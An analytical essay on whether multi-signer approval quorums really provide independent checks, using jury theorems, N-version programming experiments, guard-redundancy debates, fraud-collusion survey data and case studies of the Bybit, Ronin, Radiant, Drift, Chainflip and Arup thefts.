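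The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a newer model in 2021 for assessing how failure of one action changes the circumstances of the next, rather than only grading how much the two actions have in common. That is probably a better approach for signers too. For example, the second officer may check the payment less carefully because the first officer's approval is already on the screen.

Dependence can also help the company. In Swain and Guttmann's example, a mistake sets off an alarm and the operator then takes more care. They left such negative dependence out of their calculations because they thought it was rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a nuclear plant. It could be more common among signers, since an officer who becomes suspicious can warn the others.

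All these formulas were designed for accidents. The stated purpose of the final edition, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, is to estimate how human error affects safety equipment. When an adversary can use what they learn from each officer to compromise the next, "low" and "moderate" look optimistic as default choices.

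### When each signer is easy to capture

So far p has averaged 0.05. A 3-of-5 quorum is more likely to be captured than a single signer once p passes one half, as in the example of slowly stolen keys. At p = 0.8, with fully independent signers, the binomial formula gives a capture probability of 0.94.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns a group that chooses between a right and a wrong answer by majority vote. If each voter is independently right more than half of the time, adding voters makes the majority more reliable, and with enough voters it is almost certain to be right. If each voter is right less than half of the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and the best group size is one. For a quorum, the right answer is to refuse the adversary's request, so adding officers makes the majority more likely to refuse if each independently refuses 95% of the time,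 but less likely if each refuses only 20% of the time.

The turning point is at one half only when the threshold is a bare majority. Other thresholds move it:

| Threshold | Safer than a single signer if p is | Capture at p = 0.05 | Capture at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | below 13% | 0.023 | 0.99 |
| 3-of-5 | below 50% | 0.0012 | 0.94 |
| 4-of-5 | below 87% | 0.00003 | 0.74 |
| 5-of-5 | any value below 100% | 0.0000003 | 0.33 |

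Requiring unanimity works best, but it still fails one time in three at p = 0.8. Reducing the risk to one in a thousand would take 31 independent officers who all had to agree, and any one of them could block a legitimate payment. At p = 0.05, three officers would be enough.

High p and correlation are separate problems, although both can defeat a quorum. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) makes the same distinction for voters. If their votes are correlated, for example because they have talked to each other or used the same sources, one has to worry about the correlation as well as about their competence. Changing only the correlation in the company's quorum shows how different the two problems are:

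| Chance of capturing each officer | 3-of-5 capture if officers are independent | 3-of-5 capture if all five always fall or hold together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0012 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Complete dependence makes the quorum 43 times as likely to be captured at p = 0.05, but slightly less likely at p = 0.8, because all the officers hold out together 20% of the time. A company facing an attacker this strong therefore gains nothing from making the officers in a 3-of-5 quorum more independent. It first has to make each officer harder to capture or raise the threshold.

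An average can conceal a high p. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives an example in which Bob is the better candidate. A number t is drawn at random between some small minimum and 1, and every voter then independently votes for Bob with probability t. If the minimum is 0.1, the average voter picks Bob 55% of the time, but a huge electorate elects him only when t exceeds one half, which happens 56% of the time. Condorcet's theorem does not guarantee his victory, because all the voters share the same t. Adding voters does not help when t is below one half, because each voter is then more likely than not to be wrong.

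The expert attackers have the same effect on the officers. Although p averages only 0.05, it is 0.9 whenever an expert attacks. The high correlation in that example comes entirely from mixing cases where p is very low with cases where it is very high. If the company could tell which attacks came from experts, the correlation would disappear from its calculations, but the experts would still succeed 99% of the time. Rules that keep officers from talking to each other would not help, because the officers were not influencing each other.

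Differences among officers also start to matter when their average chance of capture is high. *More, better or different?* (2024) discusses a theorem by Hoeffding about which mix of voters is most likely to produce a correct majority at a given average ability. With three voters who are right 70% of the time on average, the best mix has two who are always right and one who is right only 10% of the time. An adversary would want the equivalent mix among signers. If the average chance of capture is 0.6, the adversary captures a quorum of five equal and independent officers with probability 0.68. If three of the five always give in and two never do, the average is the same, but the adversary captures the quorum every time.

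### What a designer would have to estimate

To calculate the risk reliably, the company would first have to know p for a specific kind of attack. An officer who resists one email 95% of the time may not resist a month of phone calls. If an attacker could try ten times, with an independent 5% chance of success each time, p would be 0.40.

It would also need to know how captures go together. Testing each officer separately can't show this. Suppose that the company hires testers to run 1,000 campaigns, each aimed at all five officers:

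| Result of 1,000 campaigns | Independent captures | Attackers vary in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Total officers captured | 250 | 250 |
| Campaigns that capture at least one officer | 226 | 75 |
| Campaigns that capture at least three | 1 | 50 |

The total number of captures doesn't show whether signers were compromised independently or together. To tell the difference, the company has to record which captures came from the same campaign and let the testers continue after their first success, but many phishing tests do neither.

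Without evidence about dependence, the probability of capture can only be placed within a wide range. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) summarizes methods for calculating with partial information about dependence, or none. For a 3-of-5 quorum in which each officer has a 5% risk of compromise, the probability of capture could be anywhere from 0 to 0.083. It is zero if no two officers are ever compromised in the same attack. It reaches 0.083 if every successful attack compromises exactly three officers, a different three each time. This upper limit is higher than the risk with a single officer and about 72 times the figure under independence. An adversary who stops after compromising a quorum would come closer to this limit than one who attacks every officer.

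The most important estimate in the varying-skill model is the share of attackers who are experts, because the risk to the quorum almost exactly equals that share. If it rose from 5% to 10%, the risk would double, while doubling the success rate of ordinary attackers would barely affect the risk. The share is also the hardest number to estimate, because experts are rare and the company has the least data about them. After 100 attacks without a capture, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 3%. It would need around 2,600 such attacks to show with the same confidence that the risk is no higher than the 0.0012 from the independent calculation.

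Even a record of 2,600 attacks would cover only past attackers. Engineers can learn from a pump's failure record because the physical causes stay much the same from year to year, but people who attack companies improve. They share methods, buy new tools and practise on other victims, none of which appears in this company's records. They also choose when to attack, so a capable adversary may leave no trace until it is ready. If its attack succeeds unnoticed, the company will record it as a failure or not at all.

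If attackers suddenly became more skilled, the old average would no longer reflect the risk. Suppose a new tool raises the share of attackers who perform like experts from 5% to 50%. The risk to the quorum also rises from 5% to 50%, but the company's records still show officers resisting 95% of attacks. More years of data from before the tool would make the company more confident in that outdated figure.

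The company can still make conditional statements, such as that an attacker with an independent 30% chance of capturing each officer has about a 16% chance of capturing the quorum. Deciding which attacker to prepare for requires judging people and tools that the company has not yet met.

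## Do people and systems that check each other fail independently in practice?

People and systems that check each other usually do not fail independently. Programs written separately by different people fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, guards may relax because they have colleagues, and about half of the workplace frauds in a large survey involved more than one person. How dependent the failures are varies widely between settings, and a second check usually still helps. This evidence covers mistakes, slackness and ordinary dishonesty, so it shows how much dependence exists before a deliberate attack adds to it.

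### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The cleanest test comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, a computer runs every version on the same input, and the majority answer is used. The versions in effect form a quorum. Engineers were already using two-version systems in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling when *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

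Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million such inputs could represent about twenty years of real use.

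Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

The failure rates they published for each program also show how the excess grows with the number of programs involved:

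| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 551 | about 126 |
| Three or more | 704 | about 0.5 |

From the same figures one can work out how a majority vote would have done, with the voting programs picked at random from the 27:

| | Failures per million inputs | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
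| Majority of three wrong | 37 | 1.1 |
| Majority of five wrong | 9.6 | 0.0016 |

In the last row, programs replace the officers in the company's 3-of-5 rule. Five programs failed about 73 times less often than one, but about 6,000 times more often than they would have if they had been independent. Going from three programs to five cut failures fourfold, instead of the roughly 700-fold expected if they had been independent.

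The programs' failures were only weakly associated. When one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, which is below "low" dependence on the scale that nuclear engineers use for human error. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been 0.05%. When individual failures are this rare, even a small shared component accounts for most of the joint failures. If a company's officers are each very hard to fool, most of its remaining risk should therefore come from whatever they have in common.

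### Why separate authors failed together

Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because all those found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 inputs, where chance would have produced about two joint failures.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which one can check from the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear.

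But programs with the same mistake did not always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson later found that seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, could also make programs fail on the same inputs.

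They hypothesize that some parts of any problem are harder than others. If so, failures cluster on difficult inputs, much as they cluster on experts in the earlier example of con artists of unknown skill. Two officers could approve the same false invoice for different reasons, one because she doesn't know the supplier and the other because he misreads the contract, but their failures would still be linked because the invoice was hard to judge.

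Another hypothesis is that testing catches the mistakes that only one author makes and misses the ones that many authors make. That seems plausible for officers too. If the people who write a company's training exercises share the officers' blind spots, the officers can all pass and still be vulnerable to the same trick.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the study for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

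The main complaint was that the students had worked too casually, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. In one of those, single programs failed on 27% of inputs and three voting together on 20%. (They conceded that this comparison may be unfair, because the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.)

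The critics also cited a newer UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages. The 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied, I think decisively, that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, since different faults can cause failures on the same input, and that they could find no sign that UCLA had tested for independence.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a vote produces a wrong result only when the majority give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is surely true for an aircraft, but a payment quorum is safe when the signers disagree and no payment is made. Even so, Joseph's point gives the company little reassurance, because the only wrong answer to a fraudulent payment is to approve it, so any three officers who answer wrongly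 will agree.

The best evidence against the critics is a second experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* by a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA. According to Knight and Leveson, it used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's, and the group included John Kelly, one of the critics. This experiment also found that failures were not independent. The average program failed on 0.6% of inputs, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 0.02%. If the three programs had been equally reliable and independent, the vote would have failed on about 0.01%. The excess was therefore roughly twofold, compared with more than thirtyfold in the first experiment. Both experiments found dependence, but they give no single figure that could be applied to another system.

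Knight and Leveson said that their result applied to one problem and might not extend to others, and that voting could still be useful, which is a narrower claim than their critics supposed. They opposed relying on voting for extreme reliability, such as the one failure in a billion hours that aviation authorities expect of critical systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level. A company that wants to claim a one-in-a-million risk of capture has the same difficulty and far fewer test cases.

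### When the checkers know about each other

Unlike programs, people might work less carefully because others are doing the same job. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make a site less secure and described three ways this could happen.

The first is a common-mode error, one fault that makes every component fail. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains it with aircraft engines. A four-engine aircraft is less likely than a two-engine one to lose all power, but more likely to be destroyed by an engine fire. Similarly, each added guard increases the chance of hiring an insider who helps the attackers. A quorum reduces this risk because one corrupt officer can't approve a payment alone. It loses that advantage if one officer can sabotage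 the others, for example by tampering with the approval software that all five use.

Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people make less effort because they believe others will do the job. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. The company would be overcompensating if it allowed larger payments because it had more signers.

How much any of this matters depends on its strength. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a proportional reduction is more plausible and changes the picture dramatically. The chance that at least one guard is effective works out as follows:

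| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two guards are best under Sagan's assumption and six are useless, but six are much better than one under either of Bunn's assumptions. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was closest to the truth. He also gave reasons why guards might become more effective in larger groups. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and they might fight if they had more colleagues. A larger force can also put two people on every critical task.

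The company can calculate how much shirking would cancel the benefit of its quorum. Suppose an officer who signs alone has a 5% chance of being captured. If belonging to a 3-of-5 quorum makes each officer careless enough to double that chance, the chance that at least three are captured is still only about 0.9%. Each officer's chance would have to rise to about 19%, almost four times the original, before the quorum was no safer than one careful signer. This assumes that the officers remain independent of each other. If they all become careless about the same payments, the quorum loses its advantage at a lower individual risk.

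Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. In the model, common-mode errors caused extra guards to reduce security. Shirking wasted some of the guards' effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not make extra guards reduce security, but it left the site more vulnerable to common-mode errors. These results depend heavily on the model's assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, which makes infiltration easier with every round of hiring. An organization that expanded its screening and supervision along with its staff might not see this effect.

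Bunn suggested collecting real data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites, but he recognized that guards are less likely to shirk when they know an exercise is under way. Officers told that a test payment was coming would also be less likely to shirk.

### How often fraud takes more than one person

Shirking is a failure of attention. Separation of duties can also fail because two people agree to cheat, and here there are figures from real cases. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about frauds that people commit against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories:

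| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

About half of the frauds in ACFE's survey involved at least two people. The median loss was almost six times as large with three or more perpetrators as with one. The share of cases with collusion ranged from 33% to 72% across the survey's eight regions. ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can work together to get around controls.

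The survey counts only frauds that somebody discovered and leaves out every attempt that failed because a colleague refused, so these figures don't show a 49% chance that a second signer will join a dishonest first one. Suppose 1,000 dishonest clerks each need a colleague's help to pass a false payment, and 20 get it. If investigators discover all 20 frauds, every recorded case will involve collusion, even though separation of duties stopped 98% of the attempts.

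ACFE's case selection adds another distortion. It asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. If groups steal more, this selection overstates how common group fraud is. Undiscovered frauds could bias the figure in either direction. Accomplices can help hide a theft, but each is also another person who might talk, and tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the survey.

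Many of the accomplices were not in a position to approve anything. Other employees made up 48% of them, vendors 29% and customers 11%. A purchasing manager who takes a kickback from a supplier has an accomplice, but may not have needed a second signer's cooperation. ACFE also attributes more than half of the frauds to missing or overridden controls, so in many cases there may have been no working second check.

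The difference in losses is also weak evidence, because seniority may explain part of it. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with roughly $50,000 for ordinary employees. If senior people are more likely to have accomplices, some of the extra loss in group frauds comes from their seniority. The survey does show that collusion is a regular part of serious workplace fraud. A designer who treats collusion as extremely rare, or who calculates its probability by multiplying two small probabilities, ignores many real cases.

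### Officers who ask an AI for advice

Signers increasingly consult the same AI system. If all five officers ask it whether a payment looks genuine and always follow its advice, the quorum is no safer than the system alone. If they follow the advice only some of the time, the system has the same role as the chief executive in the earlier example.

Giving each officer a different AI system should help, but probably less than one would hope. Knight and Leveson's students worked at two universities 3,000 miles apart, yet their programs still failed on the same inputs. AI models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public text, and there is no reason to assume that they make mistakes on different payments. The software on the signers' devices raises the same question. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made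 programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions of one specification. If a single model writes all the versions, there is less reason to expect them to fail independently than there was for the students' programs.

A company can use Knight and Leveson's method to test whether its advisers fail independently before it relies on them. It would give every adviser the same 1,000 fraudulent payments and record which ones each adviser clears. If two advisers each clear 50 and their errors are independent, only two or three payments should get past both. If ten did, the second adviser would be adding much less protection than if their errors were independent, but it would still be catching 40 of the 50 frauds that the first one missed.

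## How have attackers obtained a quorum of real signers?

Attackers have usually obtained a quorum by compromising several signers through something they had in common, such as a website, an employer or a new business partner. In the thefts described here, no signer is known to have helped the thieves deliberately.

### Nominal and effective thresholds

A quorum's nominal threshold is m, the number of approvals required. Its effective threshold is the smallest number of separate efforts an attacker would need to get those approvals. Two efforts are separate if success in one does little to make the other easier.

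To estimate the effective threshold, a designer can list every weakness an attacker might use and the signers each one would compromise. The effective threshold is the smallest number of weaknesses that together compromise at least m signers. Suppose that two of the company's five officers rely on the same assistant to prepare what they sign, two others use phones that one contractor manages, and the fifth works alone. An attacker who deceives the assistant and the contractor compromises four officers, so the 3-of-5 rule has an effective threshold of two. If all five officers read payment details on the same web page, the effective threshold is one, because an attacker needs to control only that page.

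An attack can be hard even when the effective threshold is low. The web page may be much harder to compromise than three careless officers. But if the threshold is one, the risk is at least the chance that this one compromise succeeds, as with the common causes in the earlier calculations. A past theft also gives only an upper limit on the victim's effective threshold, because the thieves may have overlooked a route that needed fewer compromises.

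### Six thefts compared

Bybit and Drift are cryptocurrency exchanges, Chainflip is a network for swapping cryptocurrencies, Ronin is a network built for an online game, Radiant Capital is a lending service, and Arup is an engineering firm. On Ronin and Chainflip, the signers are computers called validators, which approve transfers for the network.

| Victim | Nominal threshold | Separate efforts the attackers needed | Common cause | Did a signer knowingly collude? |
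|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, 2025 | At least 3 signers | One | A website that displayed payments to every signer | None reported |
| Chainflip, 2026 | A group of validators | One | A flaw in networking software | None reported |
| Ronin, 2022 | 5-of-9 | One | One company could produce five signatures | None reported |
| Radiant Capital, 2024 | 3-of-11 | One | An infected file that colleagues shared | None reported |
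| Drift, 2026 | 2-of-5 | One long campaign, perhaps with a different trick for each signer | A false trading firm | None reported |
| Arup, 2024 | No known quorum; one employee made the transfers | One | A video call with fabricated colleagues | None reported |

These cases show how attackers can obtain a quorum, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the table includes only attacks that succeeded. When an attack fails because an officer refuses to sign, the company has little reason to announce it and may never learn that the request came from a thief.

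The six cases are not independent evidence either. The FBI or the security firm Mandiant has linked Bybit, Ronin, Radiant and Drift to North Korean hackers, so the methods may look alike because the attackers were alike. All the known attackers were also groups of people, who had to write their own messages and attend their own meetings.

The last column relies heavily on victims' own accounts, and a company would rather describe its staff as deceived than corrupt. Willing insiders also steal, as the ACFE survey shows, but those thefts tend to appear in other records.

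### Bybit: one display for every signer

On 21 February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. This was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until attackers stole $6.43 billion from Binance, another exchange, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Links North Korea's TraderTraitor to Record $6.43 Billion Binance Crypto Heist* (2026).

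*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that Bybit's money was in a wallet that needed approval from at least three signers. The signers prepared and read their transactions through Safe{Wallet}, an outside supplier's service. The attackers tricked one of the supplier's developers and took over his computer, so they never had to approach the signers. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* says they then used his temporary credentials to enter the supplier's cloud account, and kept to his normal working hours so that nobody noticed. From there they changed what Bybit's signers saw. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports an interim finding by the security firm Sygnia that the altered code was highly targeted.

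The signers authorized the theft because they believed they were approving an ordinary transaction. Their keys worked as intended. In the cryptographers' terms, this was a trivial forgery, since honest signers had agreed to sign the message. All three relied on the same display, so they would have been deceived even if they had worked in different countries, never spoken to each other and each been very hard to fool by email. Five or nine signers would have been no safer unless at least one of them had checked the transaction some other way.

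The developer was not one of Bybit's signers, so a security team that assessed only the signers would have missed the person whose compromise mattered most. It would also miss other non-signers who maintain the software, prepare the paperwork or advise the signers.

Bybit stressed that two outside forensic firms had found no sign of a compromise in its own infrastructure. That clears Bybit of letting the attackers into its systems, but Bybit still relied on a quorum in which one supplier's website could mislead every signer.

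### Chainflip: one flaw on many machines

The Bybit attackers needed people to approve a transaction. When machines hold the shares of a key, a flaw they share can let an attacker take the shares without anyone's approval. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* summarizes the network's own report on a theft of about $12.6 million on 21 November 2026.

The day before, the attacker had registered a validator by putting up the minimum stake. It never joined the active validators, so it had no vote, but it could connect to their machines. Chainflip says a flaw in a third-party networking library then let the attacker run code on those machines and extract their key shares. The attacker signed the transfers elsewhere with valid keys, without any signing request from the network.

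Brandão and colleagues warned about this kind of shared bug. Better judgment by the validators' operators would not have stopped the transfers, because the operators had no chance to review and refuse them.

### Ronin: nine keys and one company

Ronin's quorum was, on paper, the strongest in the group among those whose exact rule is known. Moving money out of the network required signatures from five of nine validators. According to Ronin's account of the March 2022 theft, Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them. The attackers broke into its systems and obtained those four signatures, but they still needed a fifth.

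The attackers got the fifth signature from a validator that belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organization of the game's community. In November 2021, when the network was struggling with heavy traffic, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended the following month, but nobody withdrew the permission, so the attackers could still use it once they were inside Sky Mavis's systems. They took cryptocurrency worth roughly $600 million, and Ronin discovered the loss only six days later, after a user could not withdraw funds.

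The designers had set the threshold one above the number of validators that Sky Mavis ran, so somebody outside the company had to agree to every withdrawal. The temporary permission let Sky Mavis produce the last signature itself. Nine keys still existed and the rule still required five, but the effective threshold had fallen from two organizations to one. A check that counted keys or listed their owners would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, the company would have had to check which systems could produce each signature, and check again whenever an exception ended.

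If an attacker had a 5% chance of breaking into Sky Mavis, the chance of obtaining a quorum was at least 5%. Under a 5-of-9 rule, it would have been about one in 30,000 if each signer had independently had a 5% chance of being compromised.

### Radiant Capital: an infection passed between colleagues

In October 2024 attackers took about $50 million from Radiant, although its signers did not depend on one company's servers and each used a separate device. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how the attackers posed as a known contact and sent malware in a file through a messaging service.

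According to Radiant's own account, the message appeared to come from a former contractor who wanted comments on some work. The developer who received it shared the file with colleagues for feedback, and the attackers gained control of the devices of at least three developers. When these developers approved what looked like routine transactions, their screens showed the expected details while their signing devices signed different transactions.

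Nuclear engineers would call this direct dependence, because the first failure changed the conditions for the next. A developer who would have been suspicious of a file from a stranger had less reason to suspect one from a colleague. At Bybit, by contrast, one change to a website deceived everybody, and no signer's mistake made another's more likely. A company that tests its officers separately can miss direct dependence. If it sends each officer a suspicious file from an outside address, they may all refuse it, but the company will not learn what happens when one officer forwards the file to the others.

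Radiant's rule also gave the attackers many people to choose from, since only three of eleven signers had to approve. If each signer had an independent 5% chance of being captured, attackers would obtain a quorum in about 1.5% of attacks, or 13 times as often as under a 3-of-5 rule. The signers' lack of independence was probably a more serious weakness than this rule, since one file was enough to reach three people.

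### Drift: six months of preparation

Drift runs a cryptocurrency exchange on Solana, a public ledger. Any two members of its five-member Security Council could authorize an administrative action. On 1 April 2026, attackers used two members' approvals to gain administrative control, then took most of the exchange's funds. Drift first estimated the loss at about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). BlockSec (2026), a security company, estimated it at $285.3 million, and Drift later published an itemized total of $295.7 million.

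#### The false trading firm

A few days after the theft, Drift (2026) traced the likely intrusion to a group that had introduced itself as a trading firm at a cryptocurrency conference in autumn 2025. Its members knew the technology, had verifiable professional histories and understood how Drift worked. They set up a group chat with Drift's contributors, the people who build and run the exchange, and discussed trading strategies with them for months.

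Between December and January the firm opened an investment vault on Drift. It completed the usual form, attended several working sessions and deposited more than $1 million of its own money. Its representatives met contributors in person again in February and March, at conferences in several countries. They also shared links to tools they said they were building, which was normal for such a firm. When the theft happened, the chats and the malicious software disappeared. The Record describes the deleted chat as a key piece of evidence.

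Drift says that the people at the conferences were not North Korean nationals, and that North Korean hackers are known to send intermediaries to meetings. A contributor who met the supposed partners in person, looked up their employment history and waited to see whether they would commit real money would have been reassured each time. The attackers had prepared for all of these checks, which are sensible precautions against an ordinary fraudster, so having a second contributor repeat them would have added very little protection.

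Drift described two contributors whose devices the group may have compromised. One had copied a code repository that the group presented as part of its vault, and the other had installed an app that the group presented as its wallet. Both tricks relied on the same fake company, meetings and six months of conversation.

The attackers tricked two people separately, matching the nominal threshold, but the hard part was becoming a trusted partner, and they had to do that only once. Suppose, for illustration, that the false firm took 100 days of work to establish and each trick took five more. Capturing one contributor would then take 105 days and capturing two would take 110, so requiring a second approval would increase the work by less than 5% rather than doubling it.

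#### Approvals collected in advance

The signatures could be collected at different times. An approval on Solana normally expires after about 90 seconds, but a legitimate feature lets a user sign a transaction now and execute it later. Blockaid's *$285M Gone* says attackers induced two council members to pre-sign transactions that seemed harmless but contained a transfer of administrative control. Crowell & Moring also says the members signed unwittingly.

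Stored approvals help an attacker because the first signer's approval has no visible effect, so nobody has a reason to warn the second. They also let mistakes that signers make on different days add up. Suppose attackers need two approvals from a council of five, and each member independently has a 1% chance per day of approving a misleading request. If approvals expire the same day, two members must make the mistake on one day, which will happen in about 3% of 30-day months. If approvals last, any two members' mistakes during the month are enough, and the chance rises to about 39%. The members' mistakes are statistically independent in both cases, so the chance rises only because old approvals remain usable.

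#### The change of council and the missing delay

Four Pillars, a research firm, dates the first preparations visible on the public ledger to 23 March, when the attackers set up what they needed to store approvals from two signers. On 27 March Drift moved to a new council for legitimate reasons, which nearly forced the attackers to start again. They regained access to signers on the new council and carried out the theft on 1 April.

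If this chronology is right, the attackers obtained the approvals that mattered in about five days, after half a year of preparation. They may have used existing relationships to deceive new people quickly, which would make later captures far easier than the first. Or the same compromised members may have stayed on the council, in which case the attackers hardly had to capture anyone again. Under either explanation, changing the council gave Drift little protection, just as issuing fresh shares of a key does not help if the thief can still reach the holders.

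(Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol*, an account by an insurer, says that the attackers had the transactions signed months before they used them. That is hard to reconcile with Four Pillars' dates, and approvals from the old council would probably not have worked after the change.)

According to Blockaid, the new council had a 2-of-5 rule and a delay of zero seconds between approval and execution. Nexus Mutual says that Drift removed an existing delay on 27 March. Drift's statements on its recovery do not explain such a removal. For the relaunch, they promise a separate check of what each signer is approving and enforced delays on critical actions, so the council probably had no effective delay in April. A delay might have allowed somebody to notice the transfer of control before it took effect. Nexus Mutual says the exchange lost the money in 12 minutes.

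The attackers may have learned from their conversations with contributors that a change was coming, or they may have been ready to act and benefited from the delay's removal by chance. No public evidence indicates that they persuaded Drift to remove the delay.

#### What remains inferred

The public ledger records two valid approvals, but it can't show what the two council members thought they were approving or whether they knowingly approved anything. Blockaid and Four Pillars infer that the attackers misrepresented the transactions. BlockSec suggests phishing or misleading requests. Alternatively, malicious software on the members' devices may have changed what they saw or used their keys without their knowledge.

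Drift's first detailed statement is consistent with both explanations. Drift called its findings preliminary and said that one contributor "may have been compromised" and that another had been induced to install an app. It did not identify these contributors as the two council members whose approvals the attackers used. Drift also removed compromised wallets from the council, which suggests that they may be the same people but does not confirm it.

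The distinction would matter for prevention. Members who approved a transaction without understanding it needed a better description of it, while those whose devices had been taken over needed another device that the attackers could not reach. The effective threshold is similar in both cases, because one operation gave the attackers access to enough council members for a quorum.

The attribution of the Drift attack has also changed. In April, Drift said with "medium-high confidence" that the attackers were the group behind the Radiant theft, which Mandiant calls UNC4736. It cited movements of money and overlaps between the false identities, but added that Mandiant had not yet made a formal attribution. Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) then reported that Mandiant had confirmed a North Korean link. In an update dated 3 June, Drift (2026) said that Mandiant had conclusively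 attributed the attack to a different group, UNC6862, with direct ties to other North Korean groups. Accounts that attribute both the Radiant and Drift attacks to one team are therefore out of date, although the teams may have shared methods or people.

Crowell & Moring advises companies to consider majority thresholds such as 3-of-5. That would have forced Drift's attackers to obtain one more approval, which might have stopped them, particularly if the third signer had never dealt with the false firm. But the false firm had met many contributors, and winning over one more would probably have taken much less than another six months.

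### Arup: when the agreement itself is forged

In early 2024 an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. According to the Hong Kong police, the employee suspected fraud at first but was reassured by a video call with what appeared to be the financial officer and several colleagues. The fraudsters had fabricated everyone else on the call from existing recordings of the real people. After the call, the employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million). Arup confirmed a few months later that it was the victim.

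No public account describes a formal quorum that the fraudsters had to defeat, and they had to deceive only one person. The case belongs with the others because apparent agreement among several people changed the employee's mind about whether the request was genuine. The employee treated that agreement as several independent checks, when it all came from one source.

Suppose an employee thinks a request is equally likely to be genuine or fraudulent. Three colleagues join a call, and each would independently object to a fraudulent request 80% of the time and never object to a genuine one. If none objects, the chance of fraud falls from 50% to 0.8%. But if one fraudster in ten can fake the entire call, the chance of fraud falls only to about 10%. Adding more colleagues barely helps, because even ten would reduce it only to 9%. The employee would do better to telephone one colleague on a number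 already known to be right.

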